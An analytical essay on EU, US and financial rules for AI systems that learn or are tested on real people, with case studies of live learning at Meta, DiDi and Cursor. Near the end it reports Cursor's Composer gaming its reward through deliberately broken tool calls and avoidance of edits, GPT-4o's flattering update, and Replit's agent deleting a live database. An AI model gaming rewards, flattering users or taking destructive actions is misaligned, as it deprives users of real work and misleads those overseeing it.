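Most duties in the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. These are either systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, or AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. The discount company's software is probably in neither group, so the Act would not require the company to ask a regulator before testing it on customers.

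In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the second group. A system that only improves performance or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Lawmakers are thus sorting systems by the harm their failure could cause, much as engineers do. A program that saves energy in an office cooling plant, for example, would probably not be subject to the high-risk duties.

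The Omnibus also changed the dates:

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Each member state has a working regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses on the list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. The exemption is less clear for a system that keeps learning, because no earlier assessment will have recorded which changes its maker expected.

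### Testing on real people

Article 60 of the AI Act lets a company test a high-risk system in real conditions before release. The company sends a plan to the national authority, and in most cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more if the company explains why it needs more time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it without warning. After a serious incident, the company must report it and either reduce the risk immediately or stop the test.

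Participants must give informed consent in advance. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The police may test without consent if asking would make the test impossible, but then neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved.

Another condition is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The law thus requires the reversibility that Moldovan and Abbeel found missing from most practical problems. A hiring tool can meet the condition because an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. A program that injected drugs by itself probably could not meet it, but one that advised a doctor might.

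Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses. The Omnibus extended it to products such as medical devices, which must still follow their own rules on clinical studies. A new Article 60a lets each country allow tests of other products, including vehicles, aircraft and industrial machinery. Its safeguards include consent, the time limit and incident reports, but not the condition that decisions be reversible. Lawmakers may have left that out because nobody can reverse a turn that a car has already made. Consent is also a weaker safeguard for vehicles, because pedestrians near the car have not agreed to the test, even if its passengers have.

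The time limit protects participants but also restricts what a company can learn. If 500 people take part and none suffers a serious failure, the true rate could still be 0.6%. Many borrowers who default do so after more than a year, so even an extended test of a credit-scoring policy would miss them. Volunteers may also differ from people who later have no choice about whether the system is used to assess them.

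### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme for companies with new AI systems. These systems may act on real people, since a regulatory sandbox does not necessarily isolate them as a technical sandbox does. Under the amended text of the European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system over a limited period. The authority gives guidance and can suspend the test if nothing else reduces a serious risk. Small companies normally take part free of charge.

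At the end, the company receives a report on what it did and what it learned. Regulators must take this report "positively into account" when they later assess the system, but the report doesn't replace the assessment. The company avoids fines under the AI Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. It remains liable for harm to third parties.

The customers in the opening example could therefore still claim their $900. The exemption from fines matters more when victims seldom claim, because a fine may then be most of what the company expects to pay. Without it, the company has less incentive to prevent failures, and the authority's supervision has to make up for that.

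Real-world tests inside a sandbox must follow Article 60 of the European Union's *EU AI Act*, but Article 76 lets the authority lift the six-month limit and the specific condition on protecting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Lifting the time limit makes sense for harm that develops slowly. Lifting the specific protection for vulnerable people is harder to justify, although the authority must still agree on safeguards for everyone's health, safety and rights. Even with these exceptions, the tests still require consent, and people must be able to reverse the system's decisions.

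### Learning after release

Before release, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. For most of the listed uses, the company does this assessment itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

The Act exempts changes that the company determined in advance and described in its first assessment. If every learned change counted as a modification, a policy that retrained nightly would need a new assessment every day. But nobody knows in advance what a learned policy will do, so the company can realistically describe only the procedure: what data the system trains on, which limits always apply, and what test each version must pass. A method like Dejavu would suit this approach because it sets the rule for promoting a candidate and the total risk of a wrong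 promotion before the first update. The Act doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, and it is unclear how much detail assessors will expect.

The Act also requires companies to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects most applicants over 50. The employer then has few records of how well older people do the job, so the next version has little evidence that could correct the error. To reduce this risk, the company might have people review a random share of rejected applicants and hire some of them.

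### Trading algorithms

Rules for trading programs are older and already apply. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, tells investment firms how to test and release them. The European Commission requires a firm to do the following before it deploys or substantially updates an algorithm that leads to orders:

1. Test it in an environment separate from live trading, and check that it will not behave in unintended ways, contribute to disorderly trading or fail in stressed markets.
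2. Check that it works correctly with the exchange's own system.
3. Have a person chosen by senior management authorise the release.
4. Set limits on how many financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of markets it uses.

The limits should be cautious at first, and staff should watch a new algorithm more closely. The firm must be able to withdraw its orders when necessary, and it must record who made and who approved each software change. It reviews and validates its algorithms once a year.

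Several of these rules, such as those on approval, limits and withdrawing orders, address what went wrong at Knight Capital, an American firm the rules did not cover. Separate testing might not have caught Knight's fault, because the new code itself worked.

A new algorithm's mistakes can move the prices other traders pay, even though those traders never consented to its use. Asking them all would be impossible, so the rules limit how much the algorithm can do. The testing rules exempt a program that only recommends investments, as long as a person places the orders by hand. Placing orders by hand slows any damage, but the person may not notice a bad recommendation.

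Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out, so nothing in them expressly forbids a program from learning while it trades. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), addressed AI in a February briefing for national authorities, which isn't binding but shows what supervisors expect. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behaviour or risk. A program that changed its policy after every trade would need constant testing, so a firm would find it easier to train a copy and release a tested version from time to time.

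According to the law firm Linklaters, ESMA also warned that small untested changes can add up to a material one. This resembles the "bio-creep" that Feng and colleagues found in simulations of medical software. If a trading firm tests only changes that raise an algorithm's typical position by more than 10%, ten untested increases of 9% would more than double it. If the firm instead compared each version with the last one tested, rather than the one just before it, the second increase would trigger a test.

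There is little direct evidence of how well the rules work. ESMA issued its briefing partly because national authorities had been supervising firms differently, which suggests uneven enforcement but doesn't show how many faulty algorithms the rules have stopped.

### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a medical device again if its maker changes it in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to approve future changes in advance, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan along with the evidence for the device itself. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it completed in December 2024, recommends that a plan include:

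- the specific changes the maker expects to make;
- how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and release it, including the results a version must achieve;
- the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests deal with the risks.

For example, a plan might let the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans retrain it on scans from new hospitals and release the new version if it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. To detect tumours as well, the program would need a new review, because a plan cannot give a device a new purpose.

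A plan can include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals. But the FDA wants the changes to be few and specific enough to test, so a dosing policy that experimented on patients and rewrote itself would be a poor fit. Patients don't give separate consent to each update under the plan. If the maker needs to try an unapproved version on patients to collect evidence, clinical study rules apply, which usually require an ethics review and informed consent.

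The law also limits one kind of gradual decline. Many devices reach the US market because they are similar enough to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be similar enough to the version the FDA reviewed, not to a later version changed under the plan. Within a single plan, a fixed requirement, such as the 90% in the stroke example, protects against bio-creep.

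The FDA has authorised devices with such plans, but it is unclear whether patients have done better or worse with these devices than with those that go back for review after each significant change.

### The dispute over sandboxes

Critics object that regulatory sandboxes let companies experiment on the public under softer rules. The authority has to help a company succeed while policing it, and may be reluctant to stop a test after months of working together. The AI Act adds to the pressure to let tests continue, because its aims for sandboxes include faster market access and greater competitiveness.

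Defenders reply that regulators can't write good rules for systems they have never seen in use. In *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) count sandboxes and real-world tests among the Act's tools for regulatory learning, and see them as a gradual move away from pure command and control. Joining a sandbox also usually means more outside supervision before release, because most companies with a listed high-risk use could otherwise assess their own system and release it.

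That reply is convincing only if regulators and other companies hear about the failures. National authorities must publish annual reports, or summaries of them, on incidents and lessons. But the report on an individual system becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and a company whose test went badly has good reason to refuse.

Companies also have doubts about sandboxes because joining one takes time and reveals their problems to a regulator, and authorities in different countries may give conflicting advice. To reduce such conflicts, the AI Act required the European Commission to set common rules for how sandboxes work, and the Omnibus extended those rules to cover sandbox governance, including how authorities cooperate.

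The best-known evidence on the effects of sandboxes comes from finance. Cornelli and colleagues studied the British financial regulator's sandbox in 2020 and found that companies raised about 15% more capital after entering it than similar companies that didn't enter. This suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, but it doesn't measure harm to customers. For AI sandboxes, the first annual report is due one year after opening, so a country that waits until the August 2027 deadline to open one won't have to report until August 2028.

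## Which systems learn or act live, and whether failure cost explains it

If the cost of failure is what keeps organisations from using trial-and-error learning, the learned systems already in live use should be ones whose errors do little harm. Companies should also usually have adopted such systems for tasks where errors do little harm. The published record supports the first prediction better than the second.

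### Which systems count as live

Many papers describe a system as "real-world" when it has only run in a simulator or on past data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Pranjal Rawat, completed March 2026) therefore counts a system as in production only if the public record shows what the learned part controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how the company measured its effect. One paper on advertising bids fails this test because it mentions industrial deployment but reports results only on stored datasets. A study of selling large blocks of shares used 18 months of detailed Nasdaq records, but it also fails because nobody traded with the policy.

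Few systems pass. The table lists some of the best documented.

| System | What the learned part decides | What handles the rest | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | Some of the candidate videos | A separate ranking model | 0.85% more watch time than the previous version |
| DiDi ride-hailing | The long-run value of having a driver in each place | An existing program that matches drivers with passengers | 1.3% more driver income |
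| Hanting hotels, China | The average discount | A program that divides rooms among booking channels | 11.8% more revenue per available room, in a five-hotel pilot |
| Alibaba stock control | A target stock level for each product | A standard ordering formula | Stock sold one to two days sooner, with no more shortages |
| YouTube video compression | One setting for each frame | The rest of the compression software | 4% less data, on part of live traffic |

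In each case, engineers used the learned policy for one component of a system that already worked. DiDi's matching program still assigns drivers every two seconds, and the learned values only change which matches it makes. Those values update every ten seconds from live trips, so the system learns while it operates.

Alibaba's stock system has the widest control, managing more than 100,000 products across about 20 main warehouses. For each product, a neural network sets a target, and the system orders that amount minus whatever is already in stock or on its way. Engineers chose this formula mainly because it made training faster and the orders easier to understand. The evidence comes from the company's own paper, and the table compares the system with a simulation of the old one.

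The hotel chain is the only non-technology company among Rawat's confirmed cases. It could not build a demand simulator it trusted, so its program learned from real bookings. The program explored on about one decision in ten and never moved the discount more than one step from the current best. The chain limited the program to a single discount mainly because managers would not follow a room allocation they couldn't explain, rather than to prevent harm.

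Most errors in these systems are small, frequent and easy to correct, which fits the first prediction. None of the confirmed cases are in health care, and finance appears only in tests on past data. Rawat gives three reasons for such gaps: companies in these fields cannot experiment cheaply or safely, they often cannot randomise real decisions, and they lack frequent, fast feedback. Only the first is plainly about the cost of failure. The gaps are also weak evidence. The survey leaves robotics and much of finance to other reviews, and it depends on what companies choose to publish, though trading firms have good reason to keep profitable learned policies secret.

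Rawat puts the typical gain at one or two percent, although several of his own cases report more. Gains can also shrink when a system is used more widely. An Alibaba program that bids for search adverts raised purchases per unit of cost by 35% for ten advertisers with separate keywords. For a thousand advertisers who competed with one another, the gain was 6%. Engineers raised that to 13% by also rewarding each bidder for the whole group's results.

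Small percentage gains are valuable only to large companies. An improvement of 0.17% is worth $17 million a year to a business with $10 billion in sales, but only $17,000 to one with $10 million in sales, which would not pay for one engineer. Nearly all of Rawat's confirmed cases come from a handful of very large technology companies. With gains this small, many smaller organisations could not justify deploying trial-and-error learning systems even if failures cost them nothing.

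### Meta's advertising bids

Meta achieved a 0.17% improvement when it used reinforcement learning on its advertising bids. Its software bids for advertising space on behalf of advertisers, so it spends other people's money. According to Rawat, a slightly inferior policy can lose millions of dollars within hours. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023), by Korenkevych and colleagues, presents a way to improve the bids without running a half-trained policy in live auctions.

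The existing bidder is a formula that sets a campaign's bid every minute. A simple version would be:

new bid = last bid + K₁ × gap + K₂ × sum of all gaps so far

The gap is the share of the campaign's opportunities that have passed, minus the share of its budget that it has spent. If half of the opportunities have gone but only 40% of the budget, the gap is 0.1 and the campaign needs to bid higher. With a last bid of $2, a sum of gaps of 0.3, K₁ at 1 and K₂ at 0.1, the new bid is $2.13. Meta's real formula has a couple of dozen constants like K₁ and K₂. Reinforcement learning chose new values for those constants and changed nothing else:

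1. For two weeks, on a fraction of live traffic, the old formula ran with random noise added to its bids. The noise was typically about 5% of the bid. This alone reduced performance by about half a percent, and it was close to the most the company would accept.
2. The team trained on records of about 200,000 campaigns with a pessimistic offline method, a version of conservative Q-learning. It considered only bids close to those of the old formula.
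3. A simulator helped the team choose how pessimistic the training should be. With too little pessimism, performance swung abruptly. With too much, the policy hardly improved.
4. The team discarded the neural networks, put the new constants into the old formula, and ran two week-long live tests, each with about 50 billion advert views.

Performance rose by 0.17% in the first test (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.30%) and 0.16% in the second. The gain in simulation was more than 0.5%, so if the simulated and live figures measure the same thing, at least two thirds of the simulated gain did not appear in live auctions.

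The exploration was still a good investment. If the noisy bids ran on a tenth of all traffic, the new constants' 0.17% gain on all traffic would make up for two weeks of a 0.5% loss on that tenth in about four days. Even if the noise had run on all traffic, the gain would have made up for the loss in about six weeks, not counting the engineers' time.

Meta used the learned policy live even though failures were expensive, but that expense determined how Meta trained it and probably also limited the benefit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* names two limits of the method. It can find only policies that the old formula can express, and it is reliable only while the new policy stays close to the old one. A much better bidder might exist, but this method could not find it. The cost of failure can therefore partly explain a small gain, because caution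 rules out bolder changes.

### A coding assistant that learns from its users

The makers of Cursor, a program for writing code, could be much bolder. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. A bad suggestion distracts the programmer only briefly. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains the model on users' choices, drawn from more than 400 million requests a day.

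In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and earns nothing if it stays silent. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting an edit only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method needs choices made by the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each version to users before training the next. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

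The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model, runs automated tests, and releases the new version if the tests show no serious decline. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, reported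 without confidence intervals.

Cursor also found two faults in the reward during training. At first, it discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the negative reward. Engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it didn't write. Its editing rate fell sharply until monitoring revealed the problem and the team changed the reward.

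Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are more likely in live training but harder to sustain, because real users notice when the work doesn't get done. That is plausible for code that fails to run, but less so when the exploit pleases people, as with the GPT-4o update, which users in the live test seemed to like.

Cursor fits the failure-cost explanation well, but it also has an enormous number of cases, feedback within about an hour, and a reward that is fairly easy to measure. Any of these could explain its success just as well as the low failure cost could. Its errors do little harm partly because programmers supervise the work. An agent that runs commands can do serious harm, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a live database.

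### Where errors are cheap and simple rules still win

A stricter test needs a field where learned systems have not spread even though errors do little harm and feedback is fast. One such field is service orchestration in cloud computing, which means deciding how many copies of a program to run, on which machines, and how to divide the work among them. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports that researchers have applied reinforcement learning to it for over a decade, yet companies do not use it at scale.

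Khilji and colleagues used their own judgement to rate the main tasks by risk and reversibility. Load balancing, which divides incoming requests among servers, has low risk, high reversibility and feedback within seconds, but conventional rules still control it in production. Khilji and colleagues say these rules already work well, so the gain from a learned component rarely covers the cost of running it. The cost of failure cannot explain this case, but it may explain others, since the task they rate as riskiest and hardest to reverse, keeping a whole service within its promised performance, has received little study.

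Researchers usually blame messy live conditions for the slow spread of learned controllers. Khilji and colleagues tested this on three well-known learned systems from 2016 and 2019, using three disturbances: late measurements, a more extreme mix of jobs, and small deliberate errors in the learned system's inputs. Before running any trials with these disturbances, they registered nine predictions, one for each pairing of system and disturbance, that the learned system would do worse than the conventional controller that came with its published code.

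Seven of the nine predictions failed, but in several cases the learned system's apparent success had more to do with the conventional controller it was compared with. The clearest example is Rossi and colleagues' program, which adds and removes computing capacity. When measurements arrived ten seconds late, the simple controller in the comparison swung between its minimum and maximum capacity. Khilji and colleagues then built an equivalent of the standard controller in Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestration software. This controller ignores small deviations and waits up to 300 seconds before it removes capacity. The table gives the learned program's advantage in cost units. A negative number means the conventional controller had the lower cost.

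| Condition | Advantage over the simple controller | Advantage over the production-grade controller |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Measurements ten seconds late | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| More very long jobs | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Corrupted inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learned program's advantage under late measurements shrank by a factor of about 42. It also depended on how the researchers configured the production-grade controller, and remained in only three of eight configurations.

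The production-grade controller costs about 54 units more than the simple one in normal conditions, but it avoids a loss of about 940 when measurements are late. It is therefore the better choice if measurements are late more than about 5% of the time. Conventional controllers thus already include some protection against expensive failures, and a learned policy is worth installing only if it outperforms a controller with that protection.

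Another system, Decima, which schedules large computing jobs, did better, beating a stronger conventional scheduler in all four conditions. However, the released code cannot reproduce the comparison behind the 21% improvement reported in Decima's original paper. In that code's own evaluation, Decima was 3% better than the strongest conventional method. Its result also reversed at one level of measurement delay.

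Khilji and colleagues conclude that the existing comparisons can't settle whether learning improves orchestration, and they blame a research culture that rewards outperforming conveniently chosen alternatives. Their own tests covered three old systems and ran only in simulators that leave out much of what happens in a real data centre, so they don't show that a modern learned controller would fail. But this literature gives operators no firm evidence of a benefit, so they would have little reason to install a learned controller even if its failures had no consequences. The factory at Darmstadt was in a similar position after its learned heating policy did not show the predicted savings in a live test.

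### Poor data, unclear rewards and slow feedback

Data can be a problem even when a company has plenty. Rawat ran a simulation that closely matches the discount company's situation. In it, customers come to expect the average discount the firm has offered so far, and they buy less when an offer falls short of it. The firm wants to rank six policies using records from a period of completely random discounts. The best of the six is to offer no discounts.

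A standard off-policy method ranked the six policies no better than chance (a correlation of −0.04 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect). Random discounts had taught customers to always expect some discount, so the records contained almost no customers who expected none, which is the kind the best policy would create. When the records came from seven different past pricing policies instead, the correlation rose to 0.70 with the same amount of data. If errors cost nothing, the firm could try each policy for long enough to collect such records, but customers' expectations would still take time to change.

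Unclear rewards cause trouble even when errors do little harm. The capacity program by Rossi and colleagues made about 1,500 changes per test period, while the simple controller made 56. The published score hardly reflected this difference because it gave changes a weight of only 1%. With a weight of 30%, the simple controller's lead grew from 99 units to 487. An operator who objects to frequent changes would judge the program very differently from one who doesn't, and more safe practice wouldn't settle which weight is right.

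Slow feedback may become a problem even for Cursor. Composer's users currently respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Users would then respond less often, though each time they would be judging a finished piece of work.

The next table compares five settings. Its descriptions of harm and benefit are rough.

| Setting | Harm from one error | Evidence of benefit | Feedback | Position in live use |
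|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | Very small | Higher acceptance rate | Seconds | Learns from users several times a day |
| Load balancing | Small | Weak | Seconds | Conventional rules |
| Advertising bids | Small for one bid, large for a shared fault | A gain of 0.17% | Minutes to days | Learned from records, then acts live |
| Factory heating | Moderate | None in a three-day test | Hours | Short trial |
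| Sepsis treatment | Up to a death | Uncertain, from past records | Hours to days | Advice under study |

Across code suggestions, load balancing and advertising bids, the cost of failure is a better predictor of where a system learns than of whether it is used. Errors do little harm in both code suggestions and load balancing, but only code suggestions have a learned system in use. Learned systems are also used for advertising bids, where a shared fault would be far more expensive than in code suggestions, and Meta's system learned away from the auctions.

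### Does the real world set a speed limit?

The same question arises in a wider dispute about how quickly AI will change the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their joint work, Narayanan says that AI can no longer improve just by learning from the internet and now has to "learn by doing". He concludes that the pace of adoption limits the pace of innovation, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

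In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that a travel-booking agent or a self-driving car has to learn from failures in real conditions, which takes time, and that people may not want to be guinea pigs while the system improves. Prospect reports two more examples from Narayanan and Kapoor: hospital programs for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often failed in practice, and the many unusual situations that a car meets on the road.

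Narayanan's argument is broader than the claim about harmful errors. He lists safety as one of several things that slow adoption, along with unreliable performance, the time people need to learn new tools, and the need to change organisations, laws and norms. He compares AI with the electrification of factories, which also required companies to reorganise. He mentions chess as a task in which people are held back by their limited computing power, not as one in which failure does little harm. He argues that most tasks are not like chess, so AI has less room to outperform people in them.

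Events in 2026 support part of this. Waymo's cars repeatedly had trouble with freeway construction zones, and agents in ThinkingBox could often do an office task once but not every time. Even a critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields.

But the speed limit varies enormously between fields. Cursor's users try out new versions of its Composer model several times a day, apparently with little reluctance, because a bad suggestion does them almost no harm. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so efforts should concentrate on deployment. Composer blurs that distinction because its deployment is a stage of its development. Anyone who wanted to inspect each version before release would have about five hours to do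 it.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton are more optimistic about learning by doing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predicted that agents would soon learn mainly from their own experience, over months or years, with rewards such as exam results, energy use or a patient's resting heart rate. They agree with Narayanan that human data are running out as a source of progress. But they give a different explanation, which does not involve the cost of errors, for reinforcement learning's earlier failure to move from simulation to reality. They say simulated tasks had one precise reward, while real problems are open-ended and have many goals that are hard to define.

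AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. It is a poor test of learning in the real world because, as in a board game, a failed attempt harms nobody, the result is definite, and the program can start again at once.

Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, but they also expect three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment breaks or people become distressed. People can correct a faulty reward step by step, before it does great harm. Physical experiments also take time, which may slow AI's self-improvement.

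Composer offers some support for the second benefit, because its engineers corrected two faulty rewards after the model had learned to exploit them. But the engineers had to find the faults themselves, and users could tolerate the bad results. Step-by-step correction does not help with irreversible errors, and it requires someone to recognise the harm first. For example, an agent that adapted to users who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery would have flattered them more.

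The third benefit has a drawback that Silver and Sutton do not discuss. They point out that trials of a new drug still can't be finished overnight, but the delay that slows an agent's improvement also slows the discovery that it is doing harm. This delay is long in medicine, where an agent would have to wait months to learn from a mistake, and much shorter in software, where Cursor can release a new version every five hours.
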